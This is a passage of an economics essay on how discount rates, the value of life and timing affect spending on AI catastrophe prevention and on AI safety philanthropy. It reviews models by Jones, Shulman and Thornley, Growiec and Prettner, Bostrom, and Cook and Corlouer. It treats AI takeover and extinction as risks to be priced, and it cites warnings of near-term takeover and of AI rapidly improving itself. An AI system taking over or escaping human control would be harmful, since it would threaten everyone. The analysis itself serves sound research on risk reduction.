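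A programme to prevent extinction would be worthless if the first or second were right and extremely valuable if the third were. A minister can't tell from the yield which is right, so she needs evidence about the danger itself.

If investors confidently expected growth to speed up in the 2050s, the yield curve should show higher rates for those years than for earlier ones. British yields for June 2026 instead imply a rate of about 2.7% for years ten to twenty, 2.2% for the next ten years and 1.4% for the ten after that. So there is no sign of a widely expected acceleration, although pension funds' demand for very long bonds may be hiding one.

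A rise in yields would be just as hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues report that the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. By June 2026, the forty-year yield was 2.0%. Anyone who had bet on higher rates because of AI would have made a large profit, but the end of large central bank bond purchases is a more likely cause of much of the rise than AI.

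A government can use yields to work out what it would cost to borrow for safety work. If it borrows £100 million for thirty years at a real rate of 2.2%, it will repay £192 million. If growth is 10% a year, that repayment will be a burden equivalent to £4 million today, because taxpayers will be so much richer. But the yield doesn't determine δ or measure how bad a death would be in 2056. It may also already include some risk of extinction, so an analyst who discounts at the market yield and then multiplies the benefits by the chance that humanity survives may count that risk twice.

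Uncertainty about AI's effect on growth only modestly changes the value of most safety programmes. With a 10% chance of 10% growth a year and a 90% chance of 1.5%, a fixed sum received in thirty years is worth 44% of its face value today, compared with 49% if growth is certain to be 1.5%. If the value of a life rises one for one with income, a life saved in thirty years is worth 73% as much as one saved today, instead of 77%.

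When a programme aims to prevent accidents that happen only if AI advances quickly, the analyst should use only the fast-growth weights. At 10% growth, these weights are 2% for damage avoided in 2056 and between 41% and 86% for a life saved, depending on ε. She then multiplies the benefits by the chance that AI advances quickly and causes such an accident.

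## Economic models of AI catastrophe: how much to spend and how long to wait

A government can't work out from interest rates how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. Several researchers have tried to estimate the amount from what people already pay to avoid smaller risks of death. Others have asked whether anyone should build very powerful AI at all, and how long to wait while it becomes safer. The discount rate has a modest effect on how much to spend, because the danger may be only ten or twenty years away. It has a larger effect on how long to wait, and a higher rate can make the best wait longer or shorter.

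### Covid and the value of a life

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones, an economist at Stanford, suggests that similar spending might be justified. He admits that the comparison is loose and that 4% was not necessarily the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that would kill 0.44% of them.

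A second estimate uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Because the payment would protect all their remaining years, people could spread it over twenty years, at $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. They should pay at most that much to remove the whole risk, and at most a fifth as much to remove a fifth of it.

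### Jones's spending model

Jones then builds a model in which AI either kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period or never does. Before that, people can spend a share s of their income each year on safety. Without any spending the risk is 1%. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest:

risk = 1% × (½ + ½ × 0.5^(10s))

People should raise s until another dollar of spending reduces their welfare now by as much as it is expected to save later. Jones sets μ at 2 and discounts later welfare by about 1% a year. He also lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because the average person will be ten years older when the danger arrives. Spending changes the risk itself, so the paradox that a higher extinction risk discourages investment doesn't arise.

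The table shows his results when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

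Greater effectiveness can raise the amount worth spending, because less of the money is wasted, or lower it, because less is needed. The last row adds a future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average adult today.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of the runs, people should spend at least 1% of GDP even if they give future generations no weight, and in 33% they should spend nothing.

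These results look too high, because the model seems to count only one of the ten years in which people pay. In the baseline, someone with Jones's consumption figure of $56,000 a year gives up about $88,000 over the decade to cut her risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000, even before Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, so she would be paying more than twice what it is worth to her.

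If the model includes the cost of all ten years of spending, the optimal amount in the baseline is zero. Spending 15.8% of GDP is optimal if the starting risk is 10% instead of 1%, and spending 1% of GDP a year is justified if the risk is at least 2.6%. At a 1% risk, the optimal amount is still about 5% of GDP if the model includes the welfare of one future generation. Large spending is therefore justified without concern for future people only if the risk is well above 1% or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes.

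Some experts think the danger is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But those answers were not limited to the next ten years.

### Lashkari's doubts

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a conference. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he praises Jones for tackling an important problem with so little data but doubts the comparison with Covid. People knew how Covid killed and what staying at home cost, but it is much less clear how AI would cause a catastrophe or what safety spending would achieve. Climate change may be a better comparison because its trends are more predictable, and he puts US spending on preventing it at about 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

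Lashkari also shows that the recommended spending depends heavily on how effective it is assumed to be. Jones's cautious rule of thumb is that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%. Lashkari calculates that this justifies spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model's baseline gives nearly $14,000. The full model assumes that spending is far more effective, with 1% more spending cutting the risk by 0.275% at its recommended level. Neither effectiveness figure comes from evidence about safety work, because no one has measured how much a dollar of it reduces the risk of extinction.

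Lashkari also objects that safety spending can't be separated so neatly from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also change how fast companies build AI or what they build. If a rule delays a useful medical system by a year, patients lose a year of its benefits, and that loss doesn't appear in a safety research budget. He adds that people learn about the danger as AI develops. That could favour starting with a smaller programme and expanding it if the danger looks greater, although a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late.

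### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis suffice?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask a more modest question than Jones, which is whether a particular package of measures passes the test that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules. The package would cost up to $400 billion over ten years and includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

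Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the package lowers the chance of one this decade by 0.1 percentage points. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least 5 in 9, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the least favourable timing, with all the costs falling now and all the benefits arriving in ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the benefits are still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted, with a benefit of $517 billion.

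On these figures, the package passes at any discount rate below about 12%. If the same catastrophe were fifty years away, the package would pass only at rates below about 2.3%. The choice between official rates therefore usually matters little for a danger expected within a decade, although it can determine whether a nuclear waste store is justified.

The same is true of Jones's model. With a starting risk of 10% and the full ten years of costs, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 13.7%. Even a 7% rate lowers it only to 9.6%.

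The package's value depends more on how much it reduces the risk than on the discount rate. To be worth $400 billion, it has to lower the risk by at least 0.062 percentage points at a 7% rate and 0.038 points at 2%. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate than 0.1, but they defend even the lower figure mainly by calling it "a low bar". If the true figure were 0.01, the package would not be worth $400 billion at any positive discount rate.

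Their figures also can't show that AI safety deserves its share, because AI work is at most a fortieth of the budget and the 0.1 points are credited to the budget as a whole. On its own, $10 billion of AI safety work would pass a cost-benefit test at a 7% discount rate if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. That chance seems plausible, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

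Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about what the first dollars can achieve. Their package costs about 1.4% of one year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much lowers the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the effect Shulman and Thornley assume. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. But it is reasonable to expect a dollar spent on the cheapest measures to achieve more than the average dollar, and Jones's formula barely allows for this. The case for spending tens of billions of dollars is therefore much stronger than the case for spending a tenth of GDP.

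Shulman and Thornley accept that someone who gives future generations great weight would want to go further, and might pay scientists not to work on dangerous technologies or build sealed underground colonies where people train to restart civilisation. They think voters would reject sacrifices on that scale. They also expect the extra measures to add little protection once the best ones are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

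Refuges are an exception. A bunker that saves a few thousand people does almost nothing for the average voter, so its value depends on how much the survivors' descendants count. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only up to the amount that living people are willing to contribute for moral reasons. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion. Concern for later generations therefore enters the analysis only to the extent that present voters choose to give.

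### How much risk is faster growth worth?

So far the models have assumed that AI is coming and asked how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks instead how much danger people should accept in exchange for the benefits. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but carries a yearly extinction risk M. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, people should continue as long as:

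M × v < g

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption, so v is 6. If M is 1%, the yearly loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. If M is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once.

As people get richer, v rises, and with M at 1% they should stop when v reaches 10. At μ = 1, this takes forty years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. At μ = 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

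The discount rate has no effect here. The model treats all the growth and danger as happening at once, and both the gain from being richer and the loss from extinction last forever, so a higher rate shrinks both by the same proportion.

Jones's second model follows welfare over time. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest extinction risk that people should accept.

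| | AI doesn't affect lifespans | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| μ just above 1 | 35% | 57% |
| μ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| μ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make a large difference because, like a lower risk of extinction, they keep their value as people get richer, while extra money does not. When μ is above 1, the welfare that consumption can bring is also limited, so even infinite wealth is worth only a limited risk. At μ = 2 and without longer lives, the highest risk worth taking is 7.1%.

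In this model, a lower discount rate can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the rate by 1.45 percentage points in the case of infinite wealth with μ = 2. If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because ordinary growth would eventually have made people rich anyway. AI's benefit therefore comes mostly in the early years, while extinction removes every year that follows. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would also live longer.

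The 91% figure depends on a fixed birth rate, so longer lives also make the population permanently larger. In Jones's simpler example, the number of births each year is fixed and lifespans double. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would then accept a risk of up to 50%. They would accept this still enormous risk because they count longer lives for billions of people as worth a gamble on human survival.

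The value of μ matters even more than the discount rate, and the evidence about it conflicts. Lashkari points to research on how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise, which implies a μ of 0.3–0.8 in Jones's framework. At those values, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get infinite wealth. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers values above 1, which economists commonly use. Studies of small risks at work may be a poor guide to how people should treat the risk of extinction.

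### The 0.28% threshold

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is popular shorthand for the chance that AI leads to human extinction). In their model, the economy grows at 1.75% a year if AI does not control major decisions, and at up to 40% if AI takes over and serves human interests. If AI takes over and does not serve human interests, everyone dies immediately. With 30% growth under AI control, a discount rate of 3% and μ = 1.5, a planner should accept an AI takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

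The threshold falls from 45% at μ = 1 to about 0.001% at μ = 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer μ = 1.5 because most studies of individual risk-taking give values above 1, but they warn that such studies may not show how humanity as a whole should treat the risk of extinction.

Their 3% is a rate on welfare, six times the δ that Freeman and Groom recommend. They write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because patience gives more weight to the rich future that follows success. Their results support this at μ = 1, but at μ = 1.5 lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% cuts the risk threshold from 0.28% to 0.08%. As in Jones's model without longer lives, this is because faster growth mostly brings forward wealth that people would have had later anyway.

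The difference from Jones comes mainly from the value of a year of life relative to consumption. Growiec and Prettner treat life as having no value at a subsistence level of consumption and increasing value above it. Their published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would put subsistence for an American at roughly a dollar a year. At μ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. People in their model already have nearly all the welfare that consumption can bring, so further growth adds almost none.

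The next table keeps μ at 1.5 and growth at 30% but replaces their value of life with Jones's.

| Discount rate on welfare | Threshold in the paper | Threshold if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 12% |
| 3% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 16% |

At a 3% discount rate, changing the assumed value of life changes the threshold by a factor of nearly sixty, while lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% changes it by a factor of about four. Valuing a life at six years of consumption fits what people pay for safety much better than valuing it at 430 years, so the 0.28% figure is too low as a guide to the value living people place on their own survival. A planner who also cares about later generations has other reasons for caution, but they count for little when welfare is discounted at 3%.

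In one model, a planner using a 3% discount rate would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone at a known later date, as long as that date was at least 196 years away. At 0.2%, extinction would have to be at least 3,567 years away. A higher rate favours building the AI in this case because the growth comes before the deaths. Anyone who thinks that people in two centuries matter as much as people today will reject the 3% rate for this decision, even though the same rate makes little difference to an immediate risk.

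Growiec and Prettner also calculate what a planner would pay to remove the danger. At μ = 1, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. At that growth rate, giving up 87.5% puts consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise be. Most of the money would come from wealth that doesn't exist yet, so the result doesn't mean that today's governments should spend 87.5% of present consumption on safety.

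### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that people alive today have much more to gain from AI than higher consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests and ignores everyone who might be born later. He assumes that they have forty years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster x satisfies:

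(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation carries a high risk of death, but without it the patient will eventually die of the condition.

The 97% figure assumes no discounting, so welfare in the year 3000 counts as much as welfare next year. If people discount their own later welfare at 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth less than twice as much as 40 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%. At a 0.5% rate, it is about 81%. A higher rate makes people more cautious because the danger is immediate while most of the benefit is centuries away. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a higher rate has the opposite effect on the planner at μ = 1.5.

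Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of delay reduces the chance of disaster, but some people die that year whom a launch might have saved. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as the risk of disaster falls each year by more than a person's yearly chance of dying multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed.

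Suppose the risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth each year, and people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year. In the first year, waiting removes about 3 percentage points of risk and adds about 1.75 from deaths during the wait, so it is worthwhile. The best time to launch is after about four and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting removes too little risk. If it falls by 90% a year, they should wait about a year and a half, by which time most of the danger has gone. Bostrom also finds that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, and that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high.

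The discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait. The table uses the same example, with the risk falling by a tenth each year.

| | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life after launch is as good as now | 4.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |

If life would be no better after an AI launch, the main benefit of launching is extra centuries of life, and discounting reduces their value relative to living safely through the next few decades. If life would be much better, the benefit starts immediately, and an impatient person doesn't want to delay it. An official who doesn't know how good life would be after a launch therefore can't tell whether a higher discount rate is a reason for caution.

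### Objections to counting only the living

Many critics of AI development think that even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would be wildly irresponsible, and some compare it to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide ban. Bostrom replies that refusing to build it isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies may also endanger humanity. His comparison of building it to surgery is a fair answer to anyone who treats the present as free of risk. But extinction, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would leave no one behind.

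That is the main weakness of counting only living people. If later generations count too and births replace deaths, individual deaths during a delay no longer reduce humanity's total welfare. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year before the launch and 0.01% after it. Without discounting, the best delay in the same example rises from four and a half years to about 34. Bostrom deliberately leaves the interests of possible future people for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

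Choosing a discount rate can't settle this difference. Bostrom gives no weight to people who might be born after a launch, even if they would be born the next year, while someone who counts everyone may still use a δ of 3%. A government that already spends money to protect unborn people from nuclear waste would need to explain why they shouldn't also count in decisions about AI.

One could also object that 1,400 years of life is a speculative reward for a real danger. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because it leaves out the chance that AI also reduces accidents and other causes of death, but he also considers a gain of only twenty years. The highest acceptable risk is then 33%, or about 15% if people discount at 3%. Those risks are still high but far below 97%, so the argument for launching despite very bad odds depends on AI greatly slowing or reversing ageing.

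Averages also obscure a conflict between the old and the young. A healthy 25-year-old already has roughly the low yearly risk of death that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she loses little by waiting ten years for safer AI, but her grandmother may not live that long. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch. This weighting strengthens the grandmother's claim, but launching earlier would expose young people to a risk of death that they could mostly avoid by waiting.

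Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability for superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The right length for the pause depends on how fast the risk falls during it, so a government would need a way to measure that before choosing a date.

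## Money for AI safety research: spend now or invest for later?

Charitable donors pay for much of the AI safety research done outside the AI companies. Unlike a government, which usually has to spend its budget within the year, a foundation can choose which decade to spend its money in. If it waits, its investments grow and researchers learn which methods are worth paying for. But the critical moment, such as the launch of an AI system that nobody can control, may come before the money is spent, when it is too late for the money to help prevent harm. Uncertainty about when that moment will come therefore works like a discount rate on later spending, as the risk of extinction does.

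### When a pound should wait

Suppose a foundation can spend a pound on research today or invest it for a year. Write i for the return on the investment, h for the chance that the critical moment comes within the year, and q for the yearly change in how much good a pound of research does. Better knowledge makes q positive. It is negative if other donors take the best projects in the meantime. Spending the pound now is better if:

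(1 − h)(1 + i)(1 + q) < 1

With a 5% return and q at zero, spending now is better than investing only if h is above 4.8%. If q is 2%, meaning researchers learn enough each year to make a pound 2% more useful, h has to be above 6.6%.

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive implies a value for h. The table assumes that the chance of arrival is the same every year and that q is zero.

| Median arrival | Yearly chance, h | Return above which waiting is better |
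|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| 10 years away | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 20 years away | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 50 years away | 1.4% | 1.4% |

This condition applies only to one extra pound of spending. Even if AI is probably five years away, a foundation that spent its whole fortune this year would run out of good projects, and its last grants would achieve less than the same money spent next year.

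### The patient donor

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting, an approach he calls patient philanthropy. Market returns partly compensate investors for impatience. A donor who cares equally about people in every century doesn't need this compensation but still receives it, so she may do more good by investing now and giving later. At a 5% return, £1 million becomes £132 million in a hundred years. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that the fund fails or nobody is left to help, the expected sum is still about £80 million. If that chance is 2% a year, the expected sum falls to £17 million.

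Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, describe the assumptions behind this research as a constant interest rate, diminishing returns to spending, and a low discount rate that allows for extinction. On those assumptions, the reasoning that gives a society's best saving rate also gives the share of her capital that a donor should spend each year:

share = i − (i − d) / η

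Here d is her yearly discount rate, which includes every risk that the money comes too late. The parameter η measures how quickly the effect of an extra pound falls as she spends more in the same year. At η = 1, doubling the year's spending halves the good that another pound does. The table assumes a 5% return.

| Discount rate, d | η = 0.7 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Never spends | 0.5% | 2.75% |
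| 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 12% | 10% | 7.5% |

In the top left case, the donor keeps postponing for the same reason that Keeler and Cretin's health fund never saves anybody. At a discount rate of 10%, she should spend quickly whatever the value of η. The case for patience therefore depends on a low d, and d is not low for a donor who expects a dangerous technology within ten years.

The argument also assumes that later trustees will respect the donor's wishes, that no government will confiscate the fund, and that money will still be able to affect the problem. The last assumption is reasonable for poverty or disease. If a donor waits until 2126 to fund malaria research, she may find that the disease is already gone, which would be good news. But a donor who waits to fund AI safety may miss the only period in which her money could help.

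### Early work when nobody knows the date

Before economists modelled when to spend money on AI safety, Toby Ord asked a similar question about researchers' time. He argued that people worried about a distant danger should first choose a good direction and bring more people into the field, and leave most work on specific technical problems until the danger is closer and easier to understand. Someone who recruits ten researchers in 2015 may contribute more by 2035 than someone who spends 2015 developing a method for a type of AI system that nobody ends up building.

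Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that uncertainty about when a catastrophe might occur favours doing more of the technical work early. One reason is that a catastrophe may cut long preparations short. The other is that only people already in the field can work on a danger that arrives in five years, while many others will have a chance to work on one that arrives in fifty.

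He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so that each doubling of the work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total. If the field will put in 100 researcher-years when AI comes early and 1,000 when it comes late, another researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the early case. Preparing for the early case is then as valuable as preparing for the late one, even if the early case is only a tenth as likely.

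Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. His first model multiplies three ratios, for which he collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total:

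0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if aimed at early arrival. His second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was three times as much for the late problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes late-arrival work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-arrival work.

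Each estimate came from only five to eight people, who disagreed widely. In the first model, combining their lowest answers gives 0.12 and combining their highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work had similar value and that the field might be neglecting early arrival.

His point about early arrival also lowers the threshold for spending now. Suppose a pound of research does three times as much good if AI arrives this year as if it arrives later, because so few people will have worked on the problem. Spending now is then better than investing at a 5% return if h is above 1.6%, rather than 4.8%. The adjustment is smaller for research that takes years to produce anything useful.

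### Two models of how fast to spend

Michael Dickens built a simple model to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is close. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much of a fixed fortune to spend on safety research and how much to leave invested. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if the donors haven't funded enough research by the time AGI arrives. If they have, people survive and the donors can spend the remaining money on other good causes.

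If the median arrival is ten years away, the best plan is to spend about 5% of capital a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. With a median of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median a century away, donors spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. An earlier version gave no value to leftover money, and under some conditions its best plan was to spend everything in one decade. Both versions favor spending sooner when arrival is expected sooner, but the amount depends on what else the money could do.

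Cook and Corlouer's model is more detailed. A single funder starts with $4 billion for AI safety and splits its spending between research and influence over the companies that build AI. With their main estimates filled in, the three stocks change as follows, where M is money, R research, I influence, and x and y are yearly spending on research and influence:

M′ = iM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

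The return i starts at 20% a year, because donors' wealth in this field had been growing that fast, and falls towards 8.5%. The last terms in the second and third lines allow for research that goes out of date and influence that fades. The factor c shrinks as other groups compete for the companies' attention, so influence gets more expensive.

The exponents set how quickly returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the year's research spending produces 1.23 times as much research, and producing twice as much research takes ten times the money. Spending a sum evenly over ten years therefore produces about five times as much research as spending it all in one year.

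More research and influence raise the chance Q that AGI goes well, along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses its spending to maximise:

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

For each year t, the formula multiplies the chance p that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well and by a discount factor, then adds up the results. The discount rate d is 2%. The table shows the best average spending each year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. The gain is the improvement over always spending 4%, which is somewhat more than donors were spending at the time.

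| Chance of success if AGI arrived at once | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25%, gain 38% | 18%, gain 18% | 15%, gain 12% |
| 10% (medium) | 30%, gain 39% | 12%, gain 15% | 10%, gain 12% |
| 4% (hard) | 35%, gain 12% | 6–8%, gain 6% | 5–9%, gain 2% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for the last two hard cases. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, and concluded that donors should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

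When the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the S-shaped curve favours saving. Another pound spent at the curve's flat lower end barely raises the chance of success, so the funder waits until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is due in 2030, there is no time to save, and the best plan is to spend heavily despite poor odds.

Spending more doesn't have to shrink the fund. A funder who spends 12% a year still gets richer while capital grows by 20%. Cook and Corlouer also found their best plan 5–15% better than spending exactly what the investments earn. On their assumptions about returns, spending the earnings means spending roughly 14% a year up to 2030, which is more than the best plan spends in several of the cases. The best plan's advantage therefore comes partly from choosing the right years to spend, and not always from spending faster.

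They also tested a "fire alarm", a warning from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. The value of the best plan rose by 36% when the funder could spend 10% of the money in the last six months before AGI, and by 56% when the funder could spend 20% in the last year. Surprisingly, the alarm also increased early spending.

### Weaknesses of the models

The model has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A later version draws nearly all the inputs at random and lets investments lose value. In that version, the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they are a better guide than the 35% rate, which depends on AGI being both close and hard to make safe.

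The chance that investments lose value lowers the expected return from waiting, so it belongs in the decision and deserved more attention from the start. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as donors' wealth, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than a month after they published. A donor who expects 20% growth because her wealth has grown that fast may be extrapolating from a bubble.

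The 2% discount rate is hard to defend as an estimate of the risks it is meant to cover, which are extinction from causes other than AI, catastrophes that would make the research useless, and unknown risks. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one of these happening within a century would be 87%. Ord's estimate for all existential risks, including AI, is equivalent to about 0.18% a year.

Cook and Corlouer suggest that the rate can also stand for the chance that other researchers solve the problem first, though they admit that this is awkward. The rate then combines two very different events, much as the Treasury's old catastrophe term did. The donor's research is useless after a nuclear war because there may be nobody to protect, but if someone else makes AI safe, it is useless because people are already protected. The formula counts both as a loss. A higher d favours spending sooner, so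 good progress by other researchers could lead a donor to hurry.

The 2% discount rate matters less when AGI is close. At that rate, success in 2030 has 85% of the weight of success in 2022, and success in 2050 has 57%. The arrival date has a much larger effect on spending. But if the discount rate is 0.5%, the problem is hard, and research can largely replace influence, Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should save for later even if AGI will probably arrive around 2030.

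They consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. Universities, companies and governments also work on safety, and if they do enough, the funder's timing hardly matters. For example, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in February 2026 that £27 million was available for research on making AI act as people intend, with first grants to 60 projects (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, which rules out one of the main purposes of influence.

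### What has changed by late 2026

In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040, but some forecasters now expect it far sooner. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #194* that many people shortened their forecasts after METR, which tests AI systems, reported on how fast AI is speeding up AI research. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI rapidly improving itself in 2027, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano warns of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months." Zvi agrees that 2027 could be the point of no return, but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much and should also prepare for a fairly normal 2029.

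If the critical moment has a 20% chance of arriving each year, waiting a year is a mistake even for money that earns 20%, because 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96, which is less than 1. But there is a 51% chance that the moment will not have come after three years, so a foundation that spent everything in 2027 would quite likely regret it. Warnings like Christiano's are also much less precise than the model's fire alarm, since a donor can't learn from them which year is the last.

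Shorter forecasts also strengthen Cotton-Barratt's conclusion. His early period ends in 2035. If AI is as likely to arrive before then as in the following fifty years, and his other median estimates still hold, work aimed at early arrival is 15 times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival in his first model and 3 times as valuable in his second. With his original forecast, only one of the two models favored work aimed at early arrival.

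Donors may also have far more money. Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the head of the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

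These sums are for all causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that donors in their field set aside about 15% for AI safety. If the Anthropic founders did the same, their pledge alone would provide about $17 billion, four times the capital in the 2022 model, though nobody knows whether they will. In that model, a funder with more capital should spend faster, because it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Ten times the money raises the discounted chance of success from 32% to 67%.

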